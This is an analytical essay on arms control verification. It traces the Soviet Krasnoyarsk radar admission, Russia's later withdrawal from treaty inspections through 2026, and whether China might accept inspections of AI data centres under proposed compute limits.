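In November 1986 Robert Gates, the CIA's deputy director, repeated the charge in a speech in San Francisco. Kataev, of the Central Committee staff, went through the speech point by point for his superiors in a note of 24 December, which the National Security Archive has published. He wrote that the radar "indeed contradicts the Article 6B of the ABM Treaty", because its antenna faced into the country. He added that the Americans disputed the numerous explanations they had received about space tracking.

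The note did not change the public line, but it gave officials near the top a written admission of the violation almost three years before Shevardnadze admitted it publicly. Kataev wrote it because an American had made a specific accusation that someone in Moscow had to check, so outside detection had at least forced the Central Committee staff to be honest among themselves.

### Four hours at the site

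In February 1987 the Central Committee rejected Velikhov's proposal to show Americans the laser site at Sary Shagan, after its staff warned that visitors would soon see how old the equipment was. By September Velikhov had permission for a bolder visit, to the Krasnoyarsk radar. He took three Democratic members of the House of Representatives, Thomas Downey, Bob Carr and Jim Moody, along with four congressional staff members and two scientists, including Thomas Cochran.

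According to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site No ABM Violation, U.S. Visitors Say*, the U.S. visitors had four hours at the site. They saw several floors of the receiver building and two floors of the transmitter, took about 1,000 photographs, and brought home concrete samples. The buildings were shoddy, at least two years from completion, and unprotected against nuclear blast. Bunn adds that most floors had ordinary windows and that the power came from outside, which would be odd in a radar meant to direct a nuclear battle. Their hosts repeated that the radar was for tracking satellites.

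The delegation announced that the radar did not violate the treaty "at this time". The qualification presumably referred to the empty buildings, since the treaty forbade each side to "deploy" such a radar and this one could not yet detect anything. But Anthony Battista, an electronics expert on the delegation, said that if turned on it would be an early-warning radar, "not a very good one, either". The treaty banned early-warning radars at that location facing that direction.

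The State Department said the visit changed nothing and only dismantling the radar would be enough. The Senate had voted 93 to 2 in February to call the radar a clear violation, and on 16 September it repeated its demand that Moscow take it down.

The visitors had assessed the radar's military danger fairly well. They learned how thick the walls were and where the power came from, which photographs from space could not show, and both made the battle-management theory less likely. The radar's legality, however, depended on its location, direction and purpose. Satellites had settled the first two in 1983, and nobody could determine the purpose by looking at unfinished rooms while the hosts gave a false account of them. A year later Shultz told Shevardnadze that the visit had only confirmed what Washington already knew.

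An inspection could settle whether a violation had occurred when the legal question was simpler. In 1987 the United States complained that Moscow had moved parts of missile-defence radars from a test range to Gomel, in Soviet Belarus. Moscow invited American inspectors there. Keeping the parts at Gomel was a violation whatever their purpose, so the visit left little to argue about. The Soviet Union later destroyed the parts.

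### What Moscow wanted in return

By the time of the visit, Soviet negotiators had been trying for two years to get something in exchange for the radar. Bunn lists the offers below.

| Date | Soviet offer | Price |
|---|---|---|
| October 1985 | Stop construction | The United States gives up new radars at Thule (Greenland) and Fylingdales (Britain) |
| October 1987 | Stop construction | None |
| July 1988 | Dismantle the equipment but keep the building | The United States keeps to the traditional reading of the ABM Treaty |
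| September 1988 | Turn the site into an international centre for space research | None |
| May 1989 (reported) | Dismantle everything | The United States keeps to the traditional reading |
| September 1989 | Dismantle everything | None |

The complaint about Thule and Fylingdales had substance. The treaty restricted large phased-array radars (which steer their beams electronically) outside a country's own territory, and the Americans were putting them at both sites. Washington replied that it already had warning radars there in 1972 and that the treaty allowed it to modernise them. When Shevardnadze asked to send Soviet experts to Thule, Shultz told him that "what you see is not as important as what we say". He meant that the radar was legal because of its history, which a visitor could not see, but Americans had long disliked hearing such answers from Soviet officials.

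The "traditional reading" of the treaty banned tests of space-based missile defences, but the Reagan administration had adopted a looser one that would allow more testing for SDI. Moscow was therefore trying to use a radar it should never have built to restrict SDI, the programme it most disliked.

The National Security Archive's *Considerations On issues relating to “violations” of the ABM Treaty* reproduces a paper of 21 November 1987 that set out this strategy. Zaikov, Chebrikov, Shevardnadze, Yazov, Dobrynin and Yuri Maslyukov signed it. They proposed a longer halt in construction of the radar if the Americans did the same at their British site and agreed to talks about their radars. As a last resort, Moscow could dismantle the equipment if both sides promised to stay in the treaty for ten years. Nowhere in the paper did they argue that the radar was legal, and they called only the "other"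 American accusations biased.

The United States refused to offer anything in return for the removal of an illegal radar. In July 1988 Reagan's advisers debated whether to declare the radar a "material breach", which in international law would have let the United States suspend all or part of the ABM Treaty. Powell, the national security adviser, sent Reagan a White House paper for the meeting, which he introduced in *Handling the Krasnoyarsk Radar Issue*. The paper admitted that no agency wanted to suspend any of the treaty, and warned that a declaration with no action behind it might look weak. Reagan left open the possibility of declaring a breach. A more serious threat came on 31 August, when a review of the treaty ended without agreement. The U.S. *Unilateral Statement Following ABM Treaty Review* (1988) said that there could be no START treaty while the radar stood.

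By then Soviet diplomats were saying in private what they denied in public. In July Viktor Karpov, the Foreign Ministry's head of arms control, told reporters that the radar was for tracking "space objects". Over lunch in August he conceded to William Burns, who ran the American arms control agency, that the radar was in the wrong place, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*. In September Shevardnadze asked Shultz to "imagine" that the Soviet side had violated the treaty, then argued that the latest offer would correct the violation.

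Karpov explained the delay to Burns over breakfast in New York on 27 September. According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1988), he said that the site had cost "perhaps as much as a billion rubles", that many people in the Soviet Union opposed any dismantlement, and that the decision to build it dated from Brezhnev's time. Karpov had reason to stress the opposition at home, because he was trying to persuade Burns to accept the removal of the transmitter's antenna alone. In *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk*, a memorandum to Shultz, Nitze and Timbie insisted that both antennas and both buildings be destroyed, because Moscow could refit an empty building far faster than it could build a new one.

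### The admission

Shevardnadze conceded the issue of the radar when he met James Baker in Wyoming in September 1989. According to Krepon, Shevardnadze told Baker that the installation was an early-warning radar, that Moscow had put it at Krasnoyarsk for convenience and to save money, and that it would be dismantled. He asked for nothing in return. At the same meeting he dropped the link between START and the ABM Treaty, so the radar had also lost much of its use as a bargaining chip.

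On 23 October 1989, Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the Supreme Soviet, the Soviet parliament, that while Moscow was defending the ABM Treaty "there stood the station, the size of an Egyptian pyramid", and that it was, "to put it bluntly, a violation" (Harvard Crimson, 1989). In the same speech he said that the invasion of Afghanistan had broken Soviet law.

Shevardnadze also said that the leadership had needed four years to sort out the truth about the station. Hoffman calls this dubious, because Shevardnadze had signed the paper of November 1987. His signature does not prove that he had read Kataev's note, and the paper stops short of conceding a violation. But anyone who signed it knew the American case in detail, and a year later he based an argument on a hypothetical violation that matched the real one, so it is hard to believe that he was still in doubt in 1989.

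The confession was easier because others were mostly to blame. Brezhnev's government had ordered the radar and sent the troops to Afghanistan, and Shevardnadze told parliament that he and Gorbachev had learned of the invasion from the radio and newspapers. But the biological weapons programme had continued under Gorbachev, and Shevardnadze denied it to the Americans nine months after this speech.

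### Why it took six years

American satellites detected the Krasnoyarsk radar in 1983, yet Moscow denied for six more years that it violated the ABM Treaty. The falling value of secrecy cannot explain this denial on its own, because the United States already knew about the radar. Moscow probably also feared that an admission would strengthen the American case for suspending the treaty, which it wanted to keep as a barrier to SDI. After 1983 Soviet officials were defending a legal position and a large investment, neither of which depended on keeping the radar secret.

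Detection still mattered, because without it Washington would have had no complaint to press. American analysts expected the outside of the radar to be complete by 1986. The new nerve agents, which satellites could not detect, stayed secret until a chemist who had worked on them spoke out.

The arrival of new officials is a slightly better explanation. The first offer came seven months after Gorbachev took office, and it is hard to imagine Gromyko's ministry letting members of Congress visit the site with cameras. But for four and a half years the new leaders kept using the cover story they had inherited, and Shevardnadze, the most important new appointee, used it too. The new officials made Moscow more willing to bargain over the radar, but only much later more willing to tell the truth about it.

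American firmness and the Soviet wish for START are enough to explain the dismantlement, but not Shevardnadze's speech. In September 1988 Shultz had suggested that Moscow could take the radar down while the two sides issued a statement of satisfaction with the ABM Treaty, which would have required no confession. Shevardnadze confessed anyway, to his own parliament, in a speech that named honesty among the values of the new thinking. He had practical motives too. The Christian Science Monitor's *And in Moscow* observed at the time that the admission took away an American argument for SDI, and argued that he had intended this. But dismantling the radar would have removed most of that argument by itself, so the public confession remains one of the better pieces of evidence that new thinking affected what Soviet leaders did, although it came only after they had failed to win any concessions in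 exchange for the radar.

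## Russia's withdrawal from inspections: what did not last

The Soviet government lasted only two years after it admitted the truth about the Krasnoyarsk radar. Russia inherited its treaties and accepted inspections for decades under leaders who shared few of Gorbachev's ideas, then stopped admitting inspectors one agreement at a time. If Moscow had accepted inspections because of a lasting national interest, they should have continued despite changes of leader and circumstance.

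### What Russia kept

INF inspections ran for their full 13 years. American monitors stayed at the Votkinsk gate until START expired in December 2009, more than 21 years after the first team arrived. In September 2017 Russia destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons while international inspectors watched.

New START, which replaced START in 2011, dropped the gate monitoring but allowed each side up to 18 short-notice inspections a year at bases for long-range missiles, submarines and bombers. The inspections continued for six years after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The two governments also told each other whenever they moved such weapons or changed their status. Bugos (2022), in *Russia Further Pauses New START Inspections*, counts 24,296 of these notifications by 18 August 2022, six months into the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

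Vladimir Putin, a former KGB officer, was president or prime minister for nearly all of this period.

### The withdrawals in order

| Agreement | In force from | Who left first | When inspections stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty | 1972 | United States, 2002 | It had none |
| INF Treaty | 1988 | United States, 2019 | 2001, as the treaty provided |
| Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) | 1992 | Russia, suspended 2007, left 2023 | December 2007, for Russia |
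| Open Skies | 2002 | United States, 2020; Russia, 2021 | December 2021, for Russia |
| New START | 2011 | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in 2026 | March 2020 |

The CFE Treaty limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. In July 2007 the Russian Foreign Ministry announced a "temporary halt" to supplying data and hosting inspections. Loshchinin (2007) sent the ministry's reasons to the disarmament conference in Geneva in *Letter dated 18 July 2007 from the Permanent Representative*. Russia argued that the Warsaw Pact no longer existed and its former members had joined NATO, that the limits on where it could keep weapons inside its own borders hampered its fight against terrorism, and that Western governments had refused for more than seven years to ratify the treaty's 1999 update.

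NATO replied that Russia had promised in 1999 to withdraw its troops from Georgia and Moldova and had not done so. Hollis (2007), in *Russia Suspends CFE Treaty Participation*, also records a suspicion that Moscow was really reacting to American plans for missile defences in Poland and the Czech Republic. The ministry did not complain in its statement that inspectors were spies. The temporary halt lasted sixteen years, until Russia left the treaty in November 2023. European Pravda's *Russia Completely Withdraws from Conventional Armed Forces in Europe Treaty* (2023) reports that Moscow now blamed Finland's entry into NATO and Sweden's application. NATO members then suspended the treaty.

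The INF Treaty ended in a dispute over the range of a Russian missile. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a ground-launched cruise missile beyond the treaty's 500-kilometre limit, and it later identified the missile as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range was 480 kilometres, and that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles. In January 2019 Russian officers showed foreign military attachés a 9M729 canister and launcher near Moscow. American officials stayed away because the missile's range could not be judged from its canister. The United States left the treaty that August.

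Open Skies, signed in 1992, let its members fly unarmed aircraft with cameras over each other's territory, much as Eisenhower had proposed in 1955. The United States left in November 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. Russia followed in December 2021. It said that the American exit had upset the balance and that NATO's remaining members would not guarantee to withhold their photographs of Russia from the United States.

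### New START, 2020 to 2026

The United States and Russia jointly stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of Covid-19, and spent about a year discussing how to restart them. In the summer of 2022 the Americans gave notice of an inspection, and on 8 August Russia closed all its treaty sites to them. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Foreign Ministry statement on the Treaty on Measures for the Further Reduction* (2022) called the step temporary and attributed it to Western airspace closures, Russian crews' trouble getting transit visas, and rising infections in the United States. JURIST's *Russia halts nuclear arms inspections under New START treaty with US* (2022) quotes a deputy foreign minister, Sergey Ryabkov, calling the American notice "an outright provocation".

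The United States replied that Russian inspectors had the visas they needed, that their aircraft had usable routes and that they could also take commercial flights. It also accused Russia of misusing a treaty clause that allowed exemptions in exceptional cases. The commission that handled such disputes was due to meet in Egypt in November, but Russia cancelled at the last minute on orders from the "political level", according to *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* (Bugos, 2023).

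By the time Putin suspended the treaty on 21 February 2023, Moscow was giving different reasons. The Russian Foreign Ministry said that the United States was seeking Russia's "strategic defeat" and had helped Ukraine attack bases covered by the treaty, so its request to inspect those bases was cynical. The ministry also accused Washington of removing over 100 launchers and bombers from the count by converting or renaming them. The Americans answered that they had held exhibitions of the converted weapons, as the treaty required. The two sides had argued about the conversions for years, but Moscow had still extended the treaty in 2021.

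Russia and the United States both promised to stay within the numerical limits. But in June 2023 Washington, which considered the suspension "legally invalid", announced countermeasures and stopped sending Russia most of the information the treaty required. That year Russia also stopped supplying yearly figures on its forces under the Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm agreement. In November Putin withdrew Russia's ratification of the treaty banning all nuclear tests, to match the United States, which had never ratified it.

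In September 2025 Putin proposed that both sides keep to New START's ceilings for a year after the treaty expired. The offer covered only those limits and would not have brought the inspectors back. In its *Note verbale dated 16 February 2026 from the Permanent Mission* (2026), the Russian Foreign Ministry complains that Washington never formally answered. When the treaty expired on 5 February 2026, the ministry declared that neither side was bound any longer.

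Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. If there was one, it achieved little. In August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that no dialogue was under way and that Moscow saw no point in making new proposals. President Trump wanted a "new, improved and modernized" deal that included China (The Brandon Sun, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have started "yesterday".

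Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that they agreed to a dialogue on nuclear risks and repeated the statement Reagan and Gorbachev endorsed in 1985, that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". They set out no steps towards limits on weapons, so there was nothing for inspectors to check. Putin said the declaration had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

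### Did Russia simply recover?

If economic weakness led the Soviet Union to accept inspectors, we would expect Russia to end inspections as it grew richer, and the first withdrawal fits that explanation well. Russia's economy had grown quickly since 1999, and in August 2006 the country paid off the last of the Soviet debt it owed to Western governments. Eleven months later it suspended the CFE Treaty. Russia no longer needed Western credit, so it could risk offending the governments that had lent to it.

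Recovered strength does not explain the later dates well. Russia signed New START in 2010 and extended it in 2021, when it was much stronger than in the 1990s, and it shut out inspectors for good in 2022–23, when sanctions and war were weakening it. *Russia Suspends the New START Treaty*, a commentary from the Polish research institute PISM, judged that an arms race would cost Russia more than the United States. Novaya Gazeta Europe (2023) carried an assessment that Russia had little use for the treaty because it was retiring old nuclear weapons faster than it built new ones and was already below the limits.

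But the economic explanation was only that Moscow admitted inspectors in exchange for treaties that limited weapons. In 2023 Washington agreed to go on respecting the limits although Russia had closed its bases, so Moscow kept the limits, which saved it money, without allowing inspections. Seen this way, the economic explanation should lead us to expect Russia's behaviour whenever the other side stops insisting on inspections.

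### Spies again

In February 2023, Putin said in language that would have been familiar to Khrushchev that the West wanted to defeat Russia and "climb all over our nuclear facilities" (CNN, 2023). Many of the people around him had made their careers in the security services, which had resisted the Stockholm inspections in 1986. If reformers had opened the country by displacing the officials who defended secrecy, one would expect it to close again once such officials returned to power.

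Their return cannot explain the withdrawal by itself, because it came about twenty years too early. Putin became president in 2000, and American inspectors kept visiting his missile bases until the pandemic. In 2023 Zhdanova, a Russian delegate in Vienna, boasted that Russia had hosted more CFE inspections than any other party (*On the reaction of Western States to Russia's withdrawal*). Putin may have listened to fewer and more suspicious people after 2020, as many observers of the Kremlin believe, but no papers from those years are available to test this.

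Gorbachev's ideas don't explain the timing of the withdrawal either, because inspections continued for decades after his government fell. Russia still used the language of those ideas when it suspended New START in 2023. The treaty's preamble commits the parties to Shakhnazarov's old principle of "indivisible security", and the Foreign Ministry justified the suspension partly by accusing the United States of violating it. But the ministry also argued that inspections were out of the question because relations were so bad, which reverses the logic of common security, under which a state has the most reason to reassure its rival when the two are close to war.

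### Who stopped reciprocating?

Moscow says it stopped admitting inspectors after the United States had abandoned arms control agreements. Zhdanova's list of broken agreements begins with the ABM Treaty, which the United States left in 2002 to build missile defences, followed by the INF Treaty. She adds that no Western government accused Washington of undermining Open Skies. Much of this argument is sound. The Soviet Union had valued the ABM Treaty enough to scrap the Krasnoyarsk radar, and Russia got nothing in return when the treaty ended. The argument is strongest for Open Skies, because Russia left a year after the United States and would otherwise have had to let American allies photograph its territory after losing the right to photograph America's.

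Russia's withdrawal from inspections can be reconciled with the learning explanation. Soviet officers had learned from experience that inspectors did little harm, and their successors do not seem to have learned otherwise from anything that happened at the bases afterwards. Russian leaders may instead have learned after 2002 that agreements did not restrain Washington for long.

Reciprocity does not explain what happened to New START, because the Americans were asking to resume inspections on both sides. The airspace closures that resulted from Russia's invasion were a real obstacle, but the two governments could have solved the problem if they had wanted to. In its statement of 8 February 2023, the ministry ruled out concessions on the treaty until Washington changed its whole policy towards Russia. Andrey Baklitskiy, an arms control researcher whom Bugos quotes, concluded that Moscow suspended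 the treaty "because relations are bad". Heather Williams, an American analyst, thought Russia had tried to use it as leverage to end American support for Ukraine.

### Secrecy in wartime

Coe and Vaynman's model, which sets an upper limit on what a state can safely reveal, best predicts the New START reversal. The war in Ukraine sharply lowered that limit. By 2022 the United States was passing intelligence to Ukraine's army, so a detail that an American inspector noticed at a Russian air base could be useful to Ukraine within days. In December 2022 Ukrainian drones struck Engels, a base for Russia's long-range bombers. Two months later Putin asked whether Westerners were now "going to drive around our defence facilities", as quoted in *Is Putin's Nuclear Rhetoric Dangerous?* from SCEEUS, a Swedish research centre.

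Russia's concern about attacks on its bomber bases was probably sincere by 2023, but Moscow had already decided to stop inspections. The ministry did not mention attacks when it closed the bases to inspectors in August 2022, four months before the first strike on Engels. It closed every site on the treaty's lists at the same time, including missile silos deep in Siberia whose positions the Americans had known since the 1960s.

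The value of secrecy explains less about 2007, when Russia was not fighting any of the CFE Treaty's Western members. Russian troops invaded Georgia only eight months after the inspections stopped, and both inspectors and the limits on Russian forces near the Caucasus would have hindered the invasion. The timing is suggestive, but nothing in the published record shows that anyone in Moscow was planning for that war when Putin signed the decree.

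None of the five explanations predicted both how long inspections lasted and how they ended. The one based on the value of secrecy comes closest, because that value depends on how an adversary might use the information, so it can stay low under several leaders and then rise quickly.

### Can a treaty outlive its reasons?

The treaties lasted to some extent. Gorbachev's legal commitments still bound Russia, which had not negotiated them, and Russian officials kept sending inspectors and notifications through the wars in Kosovo and Georgia and the seizure of Crimea. To leave, the president would have had to make an open decision and give some public justification, and for years no one thought it was worth the trouble.

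A leader who wants to leave a treaty has several legal ways to do so. Hollis explains that any party could quit the CFE Treaty on 150 days' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had endangered its "supreme interests", and no outside body could review that judgement. Russia instead suspended the treaty, although it had no clause allowing suspension. One reason may have been that Russian law let the president suspend a treaty urgently but not end it on his own authority.

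The general law of treaties also allows suspension after a material breach or a fundamental change of circumstances. Courts set a high bar for both, but governments can invoke them without going to court. In February 2023 Russia invoked both grounds to suspend New START, and Washington called the suspension invalid. In November the United States relied on a "fundamental change of circumstances" to suspend the CFE Treaty (Sullivan, 2023, *Statement from National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). Zhdanova took NATO's move as an indirect admission that Russia had been within its rights in 2007. The parallel is weaker than she suggested, because the Americans were responding to a complete Russian withdrawal and to a war.

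Inspections are also easier to abandon than limits on weapons. A state can keep to a limit by doing nothing, but inspectors need its help with visas, flights, escorts and access to sites, so it can stop inspections by not responding to requests. Russia halted inspections in 2022 without leaving the treaty, and kept to the limits for three more years.

The INF and START inspections ended on schedule because negotiators had set end dates for them. New START allowed a single five-year extension, which the two presidents used in 2021. Only a new agreement could have preserved the right to inspect after the extension ended, and its negotiators would have had to justify inspections under the conditions of 2026.

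## Whether China could make a similar turn over AI

The three-way summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 produced no nuclear commitments that inspectors could check. Trump and Xi also discussed artificial intelligence there, and some researchers ask whether Beijing might one day open its AI programme to foreign inspectors as Moscow opened its missile bases. Inspectors would mainly visit data centres, the buildings full of specialised chips where companies develop, or train, their most capable AI models. Training produces a file of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves.

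### What Trump and Xi agreed

In September 2026 American and Chinese trade negotiators held their first talks on AI, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Xi then made a state visit to Washington. On 26 September Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and would set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) adds that they promised to speed up work on military crisis communications.

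The White House calls the technology "super intelligence" and said that Xi had agreed to use the term, though Xinhua kept to "artificial intelligence". *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) points out that the White House fact sheet does not say what would count as an incident. By 11 November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that the dialogue had begun, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

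Bessent is also the main source for what happened in Shenzhen on 19 November. Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that neither side should launch a major military operation without a human involved. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), is more general. It reports that Xi called on both countries to guard against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither government has explained how the understanding would work.

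These agreements do not provide for inspection. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, writes that the September arrangements have no enforcement or verification mechanisms, and compares them with the confidence-building measures of the Cold War. The arrangements are less specific than the earliest of those measures, because the Helsinki Final Act set a threshold for announcing military exercises and the incident channel has no threshold.

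A promise of human control would also be hard to verify. Satellites cannot show whether an officer or a computer approved a strike. Inspectors at a command post could read its procedures but could not be sure that anyone would follow them in a war.

### The five explanations in Beijing

A Chinese counterpart to Gorbachev's new thinking would be a doctrine that China is safer when the United States feels safe. Official Chinese statements contain part of this idea. In a 2021 position paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes, China warned that the technology could deepen "strategic miscalculation". *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), from the State Council Information Office, has a chapter on security in emerging fields.

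But Chinese officials have not publicly concluded that they should be more open with a rival. The Arms Control Association's *China Signals Continuity in Nuclear Policy Paper* (2025) found that the same document gave only limited insight into the reasons for China's large nuclear build-up. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) thought that more transparency had never been likely. Gorbachev was also cautious in public in February 1986, seven months before he accepted inspectors. He made his first offer in a private letter, so outsiders might miss a similar change in Beijing.

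China faces economic pressure too, but less than the Soviet Union did. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump's Visit to China* (2026), a commentary from an American research institute on the leaders' meeting in May, says that Beijing has economic problems at home and wants to prevent new American tariffs and export controls. Washington could offer to relax its chip controls in return for inspection. But Bessent told CNBC that Chinese firms were ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips that China may buy, because the country was trying to build its own. Asia Times (2026) reports a consensus among Chinese commentators that more American curbs will only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient. State media have reason to sound confident, but if Xi agrees with them, he will not concede much to have the curbs eased.

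The Soviet Union also hoped to save money through arms control. China expects AI to make it richer, so a limit on AI would have an economic cost.

Fear of losing a race is a closer parallel. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, argue that China trails in the most capable models and in the hardware to run them, so it would gain if everyone else slowed down. They present this as a reason to distrust Chinese proposals, but Gorbachev described much the same motive to his colleagues before Reykjavik.

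China has not had the kind of turnover in officials that the Soviet Union had under Gorbachev. Xi has led the party since 2012, and the officials who handle AI with Washington come from the trade side of the government. They may have fewer secrets to guard than generals do, but they cannot offer access to military sites. The Soviet record suggests that the leader's authority mattered more than who sat on the committees, and Xi has at least as firm a hold on his party and army as Gorbachev had in 1986. If Xi wanted to accept inspectors, he could probably do so without replacing anyone.

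If learning explains the Soviet turn, the equivalents for China would be an AI accident or joint technical work. No AI accident has yet shaken China's leaders as Chernobyl shook the Soviet leadership. Even Chernobyl led directly only to the notification convention of 1986. The incident channel resembles that convention but lacks its list of what a government must report.

The United States and China also have no joint project like the seismic stations that American scientists set up near Semipalatinsk. Chinese and Western scientists have met since 2023 and signed joint statements on AI safety, but neither government has let the other's experts put instruments in its data centres. *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay by Panda and James McKeon (2026), proposes an exchange of verification experts, which could be a beginning.

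Of the Soviet reasons for accepting inspections, the falling value of secrecy has the clearest counterpart in AI, because large data centres and their power supplies are visible from space. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a review of ways to verify AI agreements, reports that researchers have shown they can detect facilities with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. That figure rests on one analysis, which does not establish the smallest facility that could be found, and the review says that nobody has studied deliberate concealment closely. Satellites also cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions, just as they could not see inside the missile canisters at Votkinsk.

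Besides checking compliance, inspectors would learn different things in the two countries. American firms have more to hide about model weights, because the leading ones keep the weights of their best models secret, while some leading Chinese firms publish theirs, as DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Beijing may be more sensitive about how many chips it has and where they came from. Dodge and Hochberg cite a fraud case in Singapore over servers containing restricted Nvidia chips, and Chinese public tenders that sought access to such chips through cloud services. An inspector counting chips could find evidence of smuggling, and could also find that China had fewer good chips than it wanted others to believe. Akhromeyev had a similar worry in 1986 about what inspectors would see of Soviet divisions.

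### Where missiles and models differ

| | SS-20 missile | Advanced AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Making another one | Needs a plant such as Votkinsk | Copying a file |
| Visible from outside | Bases, launchers and test flights | The data centre, but not what runs in it |
| Who holds the secrets | The state | Mostly private firms |
| How it improves | New hardware, which needs flight tests | More chips, or better software on the same chips |
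| Civilian use | None | Most of its uses |

Soviet crews destroyed 654 SS-20s in front of American inspectors, who could be sure that those missiles were gone. If a company deleted a model's weights in front of inspectors, a copy could survive on a pocket-sized drive, so a ban on a finished model would be almost impossible to verify. Most proposals therefore focus on training, which for the largest models takes thousands of chips in places that inspectors can find.

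Scher, Abecassis and colleagues have drafted such an agreement for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of AI smarter than humans at everything. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), they propose limits on the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model:

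- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is forbidden.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, it needs approval and monitoring.
- Below 10²², anyone may train without permission.

No one could keep more than about 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside a monitored facility. Inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips until engineers could build tamper-resistant monitors into them.

The limit is so low because even a fairly small hidden facility could reach the thresholds quickly. An H100 does roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision engineers commonly use for training. Sixteen of them at full speed would need about a week to reach the lower threshold and about two years to reach the upper one, but 1,000 would reach the upper one in about twelve days. Researchers have shown they can detect facilities ten times that size from outside, so satellites alone would not be enough. The draft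 also relies on tracking chips from the factories, monitoring electricity use, whistleblowers, and challenge inspections.

Counting chips would not account for better algorithms, which can make a model more capable without more chips. Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research, and check compliance partly through intelligence gathering and interviews with researchers. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. The INF Treaty gave inspectors no comparable right to question the designers of the SS-25. Interviews with scientists would expose far more than X-rays of missile canisters did. A government that wanted to hide a project could also coach the people it sent.

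Private ownership adds another difficulty, as it did for Washington in 1987. AI firms in both countries would worry about competitors as well as foreign armies. *How to Catch a GPU* warns that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may stop an agreement before technical ones do. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Arms Control Today, 2026) describes an initiative whose organisers want AI firms to help shape the technology alongside governments.

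Inspectors would also be hard to find. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, compares the $80,000 to $130,000 a year that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn with the $500,000 to $3 million that senior engineers may earn at the leading AI firms. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon. According to the paper, data centre inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, whereas inspectors at a chemical plant can ask whether sarin is present.

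Cryptography may help. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, describes methods that let one side run an agreed program on its private data and prove that it ran correctly, while the other side sees only the result. A data centre could in principle show that it had trained nothing above a limit without revealing what it had trained, roughly as inspectors at the Votkinsk gate could check what left the missile plant without going inside. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that the strictest forms of checking, which combine short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Ordinary physical inspection is feasible now, but it is labour-intensive and cannot be continuous.

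### Gorbachev as a warning

The Chinese Communist Party has studied the Soviet collapse for decades, and its leaders treat Gorbachev as an example of what to avoid. In a 2013 speech quoted in The Diplomat's *The CCP’s Changing Understanding of the Soviet Union’s Collapse* (2022), Xi blamed the collapse partly on "historical nihilism", the party's term for accounts of its history that contradict the official one. He said the Soviet party had lost its way so badly that it "could not even control the military". In another passage, translated in ChinaTalk's *Learning from the Soviet Collapse*, he said the Soviet party took power with 200,000 members, defeated Hitler with 2 million and lost power with nearly 20 million because its members had stopped believing.

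A Chinese documentary described in the Lowy Institute's *China's communists guard their future past* traces Gorbachev's errors to 1956, when Khrushchev denounced Stalin, and condemns the Soviet party for giving up its legal monopoly on power. Hu, in *The Symptoms, Damages, and Lessons of Historical Nihilism*, argues that the Soviet party weakened itself by allowing criticism of its record under Lenin and Stalin. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Analyses of Soviet Failure* sums up the official lesson as never letting a leader like Gorbachev into power.

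These warnings are about ideology and party rule, and a Chinese leader could admit inspectors without letting anyone criticise Mao. But in the Soviet Union, inspection came alongside glasnost. China has had no such opening, so a foreign report of a fault at a Chinese laboratory would be more embarrassing at home. An official who proposed inspections would also expect rivals to compare him with Gorbachev.

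The party's explanation of the Soviet collapse has changed before. One contributor to CSIS's *Chinese Assessments of the Soviet Union’s Collapse* argues that the current emphasis on ideology reflects China's domestic politics, not new research. The party's concern for its own survival could even lead it to favour limits on AI, because, as Lonergan notes, China sees AI as a risk to the regime and the party as well as to international security.

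### Would Beijing cheat?

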